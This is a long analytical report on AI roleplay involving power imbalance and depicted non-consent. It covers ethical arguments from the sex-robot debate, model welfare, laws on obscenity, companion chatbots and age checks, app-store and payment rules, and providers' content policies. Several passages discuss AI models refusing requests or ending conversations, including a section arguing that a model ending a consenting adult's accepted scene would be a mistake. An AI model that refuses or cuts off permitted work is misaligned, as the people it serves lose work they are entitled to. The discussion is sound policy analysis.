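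He considers robots worse than games, because the user acts with his own body and not through a figure on a screen. He also cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to hit someone with a fake hammer or smash a fake baby's head on a table, though they knew they would hurt nobody. He argues that people who enjoy simulated rape must lack this resistance or have suppressed it. That conclusion seems hasty, because actors and horror fans also get used to pretend violence, and few people conclude that their moral sense is broken.

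Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, considers a lifelike female robot that can say no and struggle. He argues that designing one for rape fantasies would be wrong for three reasons: it may lead to real rapes, it expresses contempt for women, and it encourages a vice in the user. He finds the first reason convincing, comparing the robot to an advertisement that links a product with pleasure, but concedes that decades of research on media effects have produced no consensus. The other two reasons depend on what the act represents rather than on that research. Sparrow thinks the community decides what it represents, so a user can't change this by privately meaning something else.

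Sparrow argues that making a robot that always consents doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would then represent a woman who never refuses sex, which is a myth that excuses rape. He concludes that there may be no ethical way to design sex robots modelled on women. Designers could still make robots that look like machines, so that sex with one represents only sex with a machine.

Danaher later softened his position in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017). He still finds the symbolism troubling but argues that designers can remove it and that societies can change what it means. Among the Merina of Madagascar, for example, a husband is expected to pay his wife after sex as a sign of respect, while elsewhere the payment would be an insult. If meanings can change, whether to change them depends on the consequences of the practice, and nobody yet knew the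 consequences of sex robots.

### Which steps carry over to text

The claim about representation also applies to text roleplay, since a written scene can depict rape as plainly as a robot can, but the same is true of a novel. Sparrow has some sympathy for the idea of a "magic circle" that protects fantasy from moral criticism, because art would be very difficult if every imagined thought counted as a real commitment. He also sets out a ranking by realism that critics might use, in which films are worse than stories, games are worse than films because they are interactive, and robots are worst because they also have bodies. Text roleplay would fall somewhere between stories and games, because it is interactive but there is nothing to see or touch.

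Danaher's step from games to robots mostly doesn't apply to text roleplay, because the user is again acting through a character. Some of the distance between the user and the act disappears when the character has the user's own name and job. Danaher's point that a player helps create the scene every time he plays, while a reader only receives it, does apply. Someone who writes half of a torture scene is more responsible for it than someone who reads one, and this seems the best reason to judge roleplay more strictly than reading.

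The idea of a fixed social meaning is much less convincing for text, because a scene that opens with a kidnapping can become a story about revenge or survival within a few messages. The argument also applies poorly to users who play the victim. Danaher sets aside robots that cater to people who imagine being raped, because they don't seem to raise the same issue. Since scenes on Character.AI usually put the user in the weaker position, objections about what the user's cruelty expresses don't apply to much of the demand.

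Judging character by fantasy also raises an unsolved problem. Sparrow doubts that patting a robot dog makes anyone kind, so it is unclear why mistreating a robot should make anyone cruel. He suggests that virtue may depend more on action than vice does, but leaves the question open. His argument is strongest for people who enjoy such scenes over a long period, because a single evening of playing a warlord is little evidence of a person's character.

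His argument about designers applies fully to model providers. He holds designers more responsible than users because building such a robot takes money and a team working for a long time. A robot maker might at least say that the customer misused the product, but a provider can't say that when its own model writes the victim's lines.

The design dilemma is easier to avoid in text. A robot that always consents represents a woman who is always willing for as long as it exists, but a model can play a character who refuses in one story and one who agrees in the next. It can also stop the story and talk to the user as itself. A companion app built around a single girlfriend who never says no is more like Sparrow's robot.

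### Being answered, and being sold to

For users in the weaker position, the important difference between a book and a model is that the model replies. A novel's villain insults somebody else, in the same words for every reader, while a model can insult the user herself and use what she wrote ten minutes ago. The forum post on OpenAI's policy favours allowing erotic chat but objects to models with no limits, because users can easily go further than they meant to and end up hurt. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of symbols. It is a strong reason to set limits and to stop when asked, and a reason to decline for some users, but it doesn't show that the model should refuse everyone.

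The objection about sexism also comes mostly from the robot debate. Danaher's 2017 chapter summarises two versions. Sinziana Gutiu argues that a female robot that always consents teaches men that they needn't communicate with a partner or respect her wishes. Kathleen Richardson argues that sex robots copy the relationship between a client and a sex worker, in which only the client's wishes count. Gutiu wants rules on design, while Richardson campaigns against the robots altogether.

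Neither version fits the mostly male characters on Character.AI very well. A more fitting complaint is that some of their stories present a jealous, controlling man as the ideal lover. Romance novels do that too, but a provider can change what its model writes more easily than anyone can change a genre. For instance, the provider could check whether the model makes the servant a woman whenever the user hasn't specified a gender and, if so, train it to vary the gender.

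The commercial objection is that a company paid by subscription, or by time spent, profits when users find it hard to leave. A domineering character could be unusually good at keeping them, because it can order them to stay and the order will seem part of the fun. Some Replika reviewers saw their chatbot's flirting as a sales tactic. A devoted boyfriend character can also beg the user to stay, so the objection is to how companies sell AI companions in general. For power-imbalance roleplay, it supports a specific rule that a character should never use its authority to keep users chatting or get them to pay.

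### Whether the model can consent

Some people worry about the model as well as the user. The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. Sex with a partner who can't give valid consent is wrong.
2. A model can't give valid consent, because its makers trained it to agree.
3. So sexual roleplay with a model is wrong.

*Is Sex With Robots Rape?* (Eskens, 2017) sets out a puzzle about consent. The need for consent explains why sex with children or unconscious people is wrong, but it also seems to condemn sex with robots, which most people intuitively see as different. The usual solution is to require consent only from beings with interests of their own. An unconscious woman has a life and a body that the act violates, but if a robot has no experiences, there is nobody to violate.

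That reply works only if models have no experiences, and nobody knows this for certain. If they do have experiences, the second premise is a problem for everyone. A model's "yes" is weak evidence of consent, because a company that profits from that answer trained the model to give it. But training also produced any "no", so a refusal isn't clearly the model's own choice either. *Robot sex and consent* (2017) connects consent to free will and consciousness, and asks whether robot consent would be desirable.

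A provider that had its chat model refuse now and then could easily make the problem worse. Danaher suggested occasional refusals for robots, so that they would represent better norms of consent. The forum post predicts that users told "I'm not in the mood" would reload the app or open new accounts until the model agreed, and so would practise getting round a refusal. The author also worries that simulated consent would give people a false idea of what a model is. A real limit, stated plainly and kept, would be more honest and would teach a better lesson.

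Even a model with interests might not mind playing a victim. Sparrow speculates that a sentient robot might not care about sex at all, in which case raping it might be no worse than stealing from it. Actors don't undergo what their characters do, and Anthropic hopes that Claude can voice other characters in a similar way, without losing its own identity. A character's screams are therefore no evidence that the model is suffering, and any such evidence has to come from how the model behaves outside the story.

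### Models that can end a conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (August 2025) announced that two models could end a chat in the company's consumer apps. The company described this mainly as exploratory work on AI welfare. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted to reduce the risk, in case it does, with measures that take few resources.

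In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Examples included requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with large-scale violence or terrorism. This is weak evidence of feeling, because a model trained to refuse such requests would probably behave the same way whether or not it felt anything. But the precaution has very little downside, so it is reasonable even on weak evidence.

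Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to trigger the feature and the model kept chatting.

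In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution says that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users in the Claude app, and that Claude should be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing. It lists the kind of consent Claude has given to its role among the questions still open. Fortune (2026) called the company's concern for Claude's well-being an unusual public stance that separates it from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

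None of this is an argument against power-imbalance roleplay between consenting adults and a model. The feature for ending conversations is meant for people who persist after repeated refusals, and a user who shouts at a fictional servant in a scene the model has accepted is not doing that. Ending the conversation would be a mistake, and it could be a worse one if the user were playing the servant and had become upset.

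Talking about a model's welfare also carries a risk. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that describing Claude as akin to a person creates real risks for its users. One such risk is that a user in a cruel scene comes to believe the model is really suffering and continues for that reason. Danaher argues that a man who attacks a robot because he mistakes it for a person shows bad character even though he hurts nobody, and the same would be true of this user. When a user seems to believe the model is suffering, it should step out of character and explain what is and isn't known about whether it can suffer.

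### Middle positions

One compromise is for the model to narrate such scenes without speaking as a character. This makes its role more like a novelist's, which is a reason to prefer narration if simulating a wrong is worse than describing one. But narration can still be aimed at the user ("he looks at you with contempt"), while a model that speaks as a warlord to an invented spy may hurt nobody. Whether the cruelty affects the real user matters most, and the choice between narrator and character is only a rough guide to that. Narration is still a sensible fallback when the model is unsure about a user, because it lets the story continue with less of the abuse directed at them.

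A provider could instead allow these scenes only in dedicated adult products. People who open such a product know roughly what to expect, and its operator can explain the limits before anything starts, which a homework helper can't easily do. But a business that sells only erotic companionship has the strongest incentive to keep people hooked. Separate products make the most sense when the provider also sets conditions for operators, such as honouring every request to stop.

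The forum post proposes leaving more to the user. Users could choose a level of explicitness from a menu, list things the model must never write, and limit how many chats they have or on which days. This respects autonomy better than a single rule for everyone. It works less well for people who don't know their limits until a scene has crossed them, so the model would still have to notice problems the settings didn't cover.

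Danaher's own compromise was to treat sex robots as a social experiment. He borrows sixteen conditions from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, including that developers start small, watch for harm, tell people the risks, let them withdraw, and stop if things go badly. Chatbots suit this approach better than robots because a provider can change a model after release. Watching for harm means collecting data about people's most private conversations, so the provider should tell users about it before they begin. A provider could start with a few thousand adult volunteers and decide in advance what would end the trial. For example, it could stop after more than a set number of confirmed cases in which the model carried on after a user told it to stop.

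## Limits set by law, age checks, app stores and payment firms

A provider that offers power-imbalance roleplay must stay within limits set by legislatures, regulators, app stores and payment firms. Most recent laws concern images or children, and few restrict what a model may write for an adult in a private chat. App stores and card networks are often stricter than the law, and a company that depends on them has to follow their rules.

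### Written fiction and images

American obscenity law covers text as well as pictures. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex (roughly, a shameful or unhealthy one).
2. It shows or describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
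3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

In *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same year, the Court held that a book without pictures could be obscene. But prosecutors very rarely bring cases over text about adults, and in a 2011 case about video games the Court confirmed that violence alone doesn't make a work obscene. A scene in which a warlord interrogates a captured spy therefore carries no risk under obscenity law if it stays non-sexual. If it becomes sexual, the provider carries more of the risk than the user, because the Constitution protects people who possess obscene material at home but not those who distribute it. It is also unclear whether a court would judge one reply or the whole story, which matters because a reply that looks worthless alone may be part of something much more like a novel.

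Britain's Obscene Publications Act 1959 also covers text that would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The Court of Appeal held in 2012 that sending text to one person in an online chat can count as publishing it. Since 2019, prosecutors' guidance has advised against charges over consensual, lawful acts between adults when the likely audience is also adult. The guidance leaves some doubt about depictions of non-consent, although prosecutors seldom use the Act, or American obscenity law, against writing about adults.

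Britain's newer pornography offences cover only images. Since January 2009 it has been a crime to possess certain "extreme" pornographic images, and in 2015 Parliament added realistic images of rape for England and Wales. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds pornographic images that show strangulation or suffocation explicitly and realistically, if a reasonable viewer would think the people were real. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for possession and five for publication. Other sections cover pornography that portrays sex between relatives, or in which adults pretend to be under 16.

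The law covers strangulation that is acted or posed, as well as AI-generated images of it, as the minister explains in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a record of the proceedings. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the start date for the whole Act, but in late August the official text still marked the pornography offences as not yet in force.

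The new offence therefore doesn't cover a written scene in which a captor chokes a captive, but it would cover a realistic generated picture of the same moment if the picture were pornographic. A product that offers both text and pictures should probably turn off image generation in these scenes rather than rely on the model to judge each picture.

### Which rules reach a private chat

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the regulator Ofcom, explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornographic content. The guide describes the age-check duty for pornography as covering images, video and audio. A private companion chatbot that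 only writes text therefore appears to be outside the Act, even if the text is erotic.

Many roleplay products have features that bring them under Britain's Online Safety Act. *Chai AI*, by the Australian regulator eSafety, describes an uncensored roleplay app whose users can publish their own bots and message each other. Those features would probably make the app a user-to-user service under the Act, with duties over the characters that users share.

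The British government wants to close the legal gap for private chatbots. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists only a power for ministers to bring unregulated chatbots within the Online Safety Act, not the crime the Lords voted for. The gap was still open in December 2026, when *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a seven-week consultation on closing it.

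Australia went further in September 2025, when eSafety registered industry codes that cover AI companions. The codes took effect in March 2026 and require services that can produce sexually explicit conversations to keep children out of those conversations by using age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating whether a user is an adult. The codes apply to text, but because they are meant to protect children, an adult who passes the check can still play an erotic scene.

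### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

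California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it may apply to general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. An operator that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The statute doesn't expressly prohibit sexual text roleplay with a known minor, but providers should prohibit it anyway.

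For adults, the most important part of SB 243 is the suicide protocol. An operator must refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the statute makes no exception for fiction. A user playing a captive who says she would rather die than talk may be in real trouble, and an operator that assumes the line is only part of the roleplay takes a legal and moral risk. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

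Two stricter laws are on the way. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | Main effect on roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Crisis protocol for everyone; limits on sexual images for known minors |
| New York S. 9051-B | Starts 1 January 2027 | Bars sexual descriptions and most character roleplay for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Starts 1 January 2027; most child protections follow on 1 July | Operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child |

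Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed the first of these in October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits outputs to minors that describe sexually explicit conduct, so it covers text. It also bars a companion from implying that it is a living character or has an authority role over the user. A companion playing a strict master does both, even in a scene without sex. An operator can offer such features only to users it has established are adults by an approved method, and a user's own claim to be over 18 isn't enough. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

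California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply its child protections to all users (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The protections include measures to stop a chatbot expressing romantic interest in a child, so an adult romance app can't realistically apply them to everyone. An operator that identifies and excludes children only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

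The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's rules for known minors from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. For those six months, California appears to have neither set of rules on how a companion chatbot may interact with a child. Other laws still apply, and a sensible operator would keep its existing protections until the new rules begin.

Some of the other states' laws will affect adults too. Washington's, for example, will require providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user. It is unclear whether this would cover a chatbot playing a kidnapper who tells his captive "I'm only human", but a provider can reduce the risk by keeping a visible label that identifies the chatbot as an AI.

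### Sexual content about real people

If a user gives the captive in a sexual scene the name, job and appearance of a woman he works with, the rules on intimate images of real people don't cover the text, but they may apply once the product generates an image of her.

In Britain it is a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including a deepfake. It is also a crime to create one of an adult who hasn't consented, or to ask for one to be created. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that the law previously covered sharing but not creation. Since 29 June 2026 it has also been a crime to make or supply tools for generating such images, and company directors who consent to the offence can be personally liable. Platforms have also had to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours since that date.

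A similar federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Older laws, such as those on harassment and defamation, cover text about a real person. They mostly apply when someone sends or publishes the text, so a private scene that nobody else sees will often break no law. The woman could still be badly hurt if the scene leaked, and her colleague can't consent on her behalf. A provider therefore has good reason to refuse sexual scenes about identifiable people even where the law allows them.

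### How age checks work

A provider can't assume that only adults will look for these scenes. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that a larger share of children than adults in Britain use chatbots, and that both groups use them for companionship.

The simplest check is to ask users their age. This costs almost nothing and identifies children who answer honestly, but a fifteen-year-old can get past it by entering a false birth year. New York will accept a user's own statement of age only when the user says they are a minor. California's proposed regulations also don't accept a user's word as proof of adulthood.

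The next step is to estimate age from information the service already has. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model based on how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use the service over time and what age they have stated. Most users never have to do anything. But these signals are indirect, so the model may mistake an adult for a teenager, for example a night-shift worker who asks for help with algebra. Companies can also use an age signal from the phone. Under a separate California law, operating systems will collect the user's age at set-up and pass an age bracket to apps, though this may not help when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser.

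If the estimate is uncertain or the user disputes it, the service can ask for stronger evidence, such as a selfie for facial age estimation or a government document. A document is usually the most accurate, but people may reasonably hesitate to attach their legal name to a record of their sexual fantasies. New York's law addresses this by requiring operators to offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must normally delete the information right after the check. Some cryptographic methods can confirm that a person is an adult without revealing anything else about them.

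Every age-check method can misclassify a minor as an adult, which exposes a child to material meant for adults, or an adult as a minor, which denies them material they are entitled to. A provider can make the first error less common by treating more uncertain cases as minors, but this makes the second more common unless the provider also improves the method.

The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* summarises a Financial Times report on OpenAI's shelved plan for erotic chat. The article says the company's system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and it puts the number of under-18 users at 100 million a week. If both figures describe the same population, about 12 million minors a week would pass as adults.

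The two figures may well describe different populations. The 12% could come from a test on a selected group, while the 100 million may include teenagers who gave their real age, so the system didn't have to identify them. If half had, an error rate of 12% among the rest would still leave 6 million unidentified. OpenAI may also have improved the system since. Even so, a provider that relied on this kind of estimate alone should expect many children in its adult scenes.

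The Decoder gives no rate for the opposite error, mistaking adults for minors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service also had 700 million adult users and took 5% of them for minors. The teenage version would then have 35 million adults alongside the 88 million correctly identified minors, so more than a quarter of its users would be adults. A quick way to appeal is therefore very important.

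### What happens to an account judged to be under 18

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically places users in this version if they state an age in that range or if the system estimates that they are under 18. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) points out that the company estimates ages but doesn't verify them.

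The teen version of ChatGPT blocks romantic and sexual roleplay. It also shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI's earlier description of its protections for users judged to be under 18 also covers violent roleplay, so an adult misclassified as a minor could lose access to scenes such as a warlord's interrogation, as well as erotica. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and they receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

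When ChatGPT's age-prediction system isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer settings. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* gives the reason, which is that teen safety comes before privacy and freedom when they conflict. Adults can check in their account settings whether the restrictions apply and have them lifted by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-checking company. Notebookcheck published instructions for this soon after the launch because any adult who uses ChatGPT could be affected.

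An adult who passes this age check gets back the ordinary version of ChatGPT, with whatever limits OpenAI sets for adults, but passing doesn't mean they have consented to any particular scene.

### App stores and card networks

Apple's review guidelines prohibit apps with overtly sexual or pornographic material, including explicit descriptions as well as pictures. Google Play bars content meant to be sexually gratifying and separately bans non-consensual sexual content. Neither store exempts text. Enforcement is uneven. eSafety describes Chai AI as allowing sexual and violent themes that may appear without warning, yet lists it as available on both Android and Apple devices. A competitor's presence in a store is therefore not good evidence that a provider's own app will stay there.

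A company can avoid the app stores by offering its product on the web, but it will usually still need to take card payments. Mastercard forbids transactions that are illegal or that it judges could damage its brand. One example in its rules is the sale of a product or service that is patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value, and the rules mention images of non-consensual sexual behaviour. The wording resembles the *Miller* test, but a card network can apply it without a trial. The rule also covers products and services in general, so a provider can't safely assume that text is exempt.

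In July 2025, payment firms' rules led two game stores to restrict adult content. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that sold games about rape and incest. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, then banned content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. The smaller store itch.io hid all of its adult content from search and browsing, including works that did not depict non-consent, while it reviewed what its payment partners would accept. It began restoring free adult works about a week later, but paid ones were harder to bring back because they needed a payment processor willing to handle them.

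It was hard to establish who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard hadn't spoken to it directly, but that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule on brand damage when they rejected Valve's existing policy. A roleplay provider could face the same uncertainty, because it normally contracts with a processor or bank and not with the card network. Before launch, it should describe its permitted scenes accurately to the processor, including any depicted non-consent, and get the answer in writing. It should also be able to switch off one category of scene quickly, so that an objection to that category doesn't force it to remove everything else.

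## What providers allow and forbid

A provider that satisfies regulators, app stores and its payment processor still has to decide what its model may write. It usually does this in two documents, a usage policy that governs customers and a model specification that governs the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes usage policies as setting out the types of content people may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. The two documents don't always match. A user who asks for a scene that only the specification rules out breaks no rule, but the model should still decline. If only the usage policy rules out the scene, the model may write it and the operator may lose its account.

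### Eight providers compared

Anthropic and Google both forbid erotica. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats and content about sexual fetishes or fantasies. A scene in which a strict master only gives orders would therefore break the policy if its purpose is erotic. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, users can ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback, but Claude should refuse if an operator wants it to demean users in ways they would not want. The test is what the user wants, which leaves room for insults the user has asked for.

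Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, though the company may make exceptions for artistic or educational work. Its guidelines for the Gemini app also rule out depictions of rape. Developers who use Gemini through Google's programming interface can turn down the filter for sexual content, but the policy still applies to them.

xAI is much more permissive. Instructions that it published for its Grok model in late 2025 placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 does ban pornographic depictions of real people. Meta's rules for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, ban using it for sexual violence or harassment but don't mention erotica or fiction. Once a developer has downloaded the model, Meta can't see what it writes anyway.

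Companion apps differ just as widely. Character.AI bans pornographic content, and neither users nor character creators can turn off its filter. Kidnapping plots are still common there because captivity doesn't count as pornography. Replika restricted erotic roleplay in early 2023, then restored it that March for users who had joined before February. Chai, which Australia's regulator describes as uncensored, allows sexual and violent themes.

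In the table, "not mentioned" means that the rule named in the first column doesn't address the question.

| Provider and rule | Erotica between adults | Depicted non-consent | Insults the user asks for | What an operator may unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Model Spec, October 2025) | Non-explicit only, except in artistic and similar contexts | Same limits if sexual | Allowed unless hateful | Insults, but not erotica |
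| Anthropic (usage policy, September 2025; constitution, January 2026) | Banned | Banned if sexual | Harsh feedback allowed | Personas, but not demeaning users against their wishes |
| Google (prohibited use policy, December 2024) | Banned, with possible artistic exceptions | Same if sexual | Not mentioned; the ban covers insulting others | Weaker filters under the same policy |
| xAI (policy and Grok instructions, 2025) | Allowed | Allowed in fiction | Allowed | Lawful uses, but no pornography of real people |
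| Meta (Llama 4 policy, April 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; the ban covers harassing people | Anything the licence permits |
| Character.AI (community guidelines, 2025) | Banned if pornographic | Banned if pornographic | Not mentioned; the ban covers bullying | Nothing; creators can't disable the filter |
| Replika (announcement, March 2023) | Allowed for users who joined before February 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Nothing; the company runs the app itself |
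| Chai (regulator's description, undated) | Allowed | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned | Users can publish their own bots |

Some of these rules are old, and a provider may change one without much notice. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a new version of the specification in February 2025, warned that not every later update would get a blog post. An operator should check the provider's current page before relying on any row.

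Nearly every provider has a rule about explicit sex, but few have one about cruelty that a user has requested. Providers mostly treat depicted non-consent as a kind of sexual content, so a scene in which a warlord interrogates a captured spy without any sex would be acceptable almost everywhere. These priorities are understandable, given what app stores and card networks object to. But a user who wants to hear why she is worthless may be at more risk than one who wants an explicit love scene, and most of these policies give the model less guidance on how to respond to her.

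### OpenAI's rule on erotica and non-consent

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, with worked examples, so outsiders can see how the wording has changed. The 12 February version of the *Model Spec* (2025) prohibited the model from generating erotica, extreme gore, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, except in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. The rule covers text, pictures and sound, so it also applies to a scene that the model speaks aloud.

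The exception for "creative" work seems to cover work in which sex serves some other purpose, and not stories meant to arouse. All roleplay is creative, so a literal reading could exempt all of it, but the rule's example suggests a narrower reading. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model may either refuse or write a version without explicit detail. An explicit version counts as a violation, even though a short story is a creative work. A serious novel about an abusive marriage would probably qualify for the exception. An erotic captivity scene probably wouldn't, but neither of the rule's two examples involves non-consent, so the model has no direct guidance.

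The same version also states that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited." Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes this sentence and presents it as a departure from a ban on all sexual content. But the Spec uses "prohibited" for content that the model must never produce. It classes erotica as sensitive content, which the model may produce only under specific circumstances. The quoted sentence led some readers to expect that ChatGPT would write erotica freely, a reasonable mistake for anyone who read it alone.

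In the *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025, the list of exceptions said "artistic" where it had earlier said "creative". This looks slightly narrower, since few people would call a quick bedtime roleplay art, although "other contexts" remained. The example no longer included a flat refusal, and its only recommended answer was a short statement that the model can't write explicit content, followed by a non-explicit story. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this approach to September 2025, when the company adopted what it calls safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as the rules permit. A user who asked for an explicit scene between a master and a servant would then get a tense scene that stops short of explicit detail.

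OpenAI also made a less visible change to who can override the erotica rule. The Spec gives every rule one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can change a system rule, while a developer or user can set aside a user-level rule by saying so. In February the erotica rule was at a level called platform, which had the same authority as system. In September OpenAI renamed that level root, placed it above system, and made the ban on hateful content a root rule but moved the erotica rule to system.

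OpenAI can therefore relax the rule for some users by adding its own message, without rewriting the Spec, which lists a user's age as one reason for treating users differently. This suited OpenAI, which was about to announce erotica for adults. Operators can instruct the model to swear or to play a sneering critic, but they cannot relax the rule to allow erotica, however carefully they check their customers' ages.

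At every level, the model may translate or correct the grammar of explicit text that users supply, as long as it adds no new explicit material. For example, it can fix the commas in a novelist's explicit love scene but shouldn't continue the scene.

The usage policy leaves more open. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and contain no clause about erotica between adults. The ban appears under the heading "Protect people", next to threats and harassment, so it is presumably aimed mainly at harm to real people, such as a faked nude of a colleague. But the wording could also cover fiction, so an operator planning a dark romance app would be wise to ask OpenAI before building it. OpenAI may grant individual partners exceptions to some of these rules, though the example it describes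 is national security work.

### The rule on insults

Insults are much easier to unlock. Under both 2025 versions of the Spec, the model should not engage in gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals unless explicitly instructed to, and only if no other rule forbids it. In the Spec's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and a good answer makes fun of his height, hairline and field. Refusing would violate the Spec, because the rule is at user level and his request overrides it.

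Users can't set aside the Spec's ban on hateful content, which covers insults based on race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The Spec makes exceptions for discussing or depicting such content in critical or educational settings, but not for people who want to hear it about themselves. This matters for degradation scenes, where insults about gender are common. On a literal reading, the model would have to refuse a gay man who asks a character to humiliate him for being gay, but could help a professor who wants similar jokes for teaching. There is a case for the distinction, since a provider may not want its model to produce slurs for anyone. But it is awkward in a rule that otherwise leaves the choice to the person being insulted.

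The roast is also an easy case. It lasts a few sentences, everyone knows it is a joke, and the professor has shown no sign of feeling worthless because of his hairline. The woman who hates herself asks just as explicitly for a character who despises her. If the rule on abuse were the only one, the model should comply with her request.

Other rules partly protect her. The Spec's ban on encouraging self-harm is a root rule, so her request can't override it. The October 2025 version applies it when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's safety or life, even if she never mentions suicide. It is less clear what the model should do below that threshold. In the February version, the guidance on supporting people in mental health discussions is at user level, like the rule on abuse, so she could in principle override it with the same request. The model would then have to judge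 what she really wants. A provider that wants the model to decline in such cases should say so in its rules.

The October 2025 version also added a root-level section on real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. A jealous captor who forbids the heroine to see her friends is a stock character in romance. If the model plays him opposite a user who goes by her own name and has just mentioned her actual friends, the same line could encourage the isolation or reliance that the section is meant to prevent. The release notes list emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness as examples of what the section covers, but not roleplay, so the model has to judge how much a fictional setting excuses.

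The Spec is generally permissive about villains. The model should present matters objectively by default, but the February version lifts that default for roleplay and other creative work, so a warlord character doesn't have to explain that mistreating prisoners is wrong.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also drops most of the rules on style and calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

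The rules on erotica and abuse don't seem to have been a focus of the revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same levels of authority. His sixteen headings cover topics from flattery to decision theory, but none is about sexual content or abuse. The company's notes on its December 2025 and August 2026 updates also include no change to the erotica rule. These omissions are only modest evidence, because Mowshowitz picked out what looked new and important to him, and a single changed word can matter, as "artistic" did. An operator whose product depends on the exact wording should read the new version.

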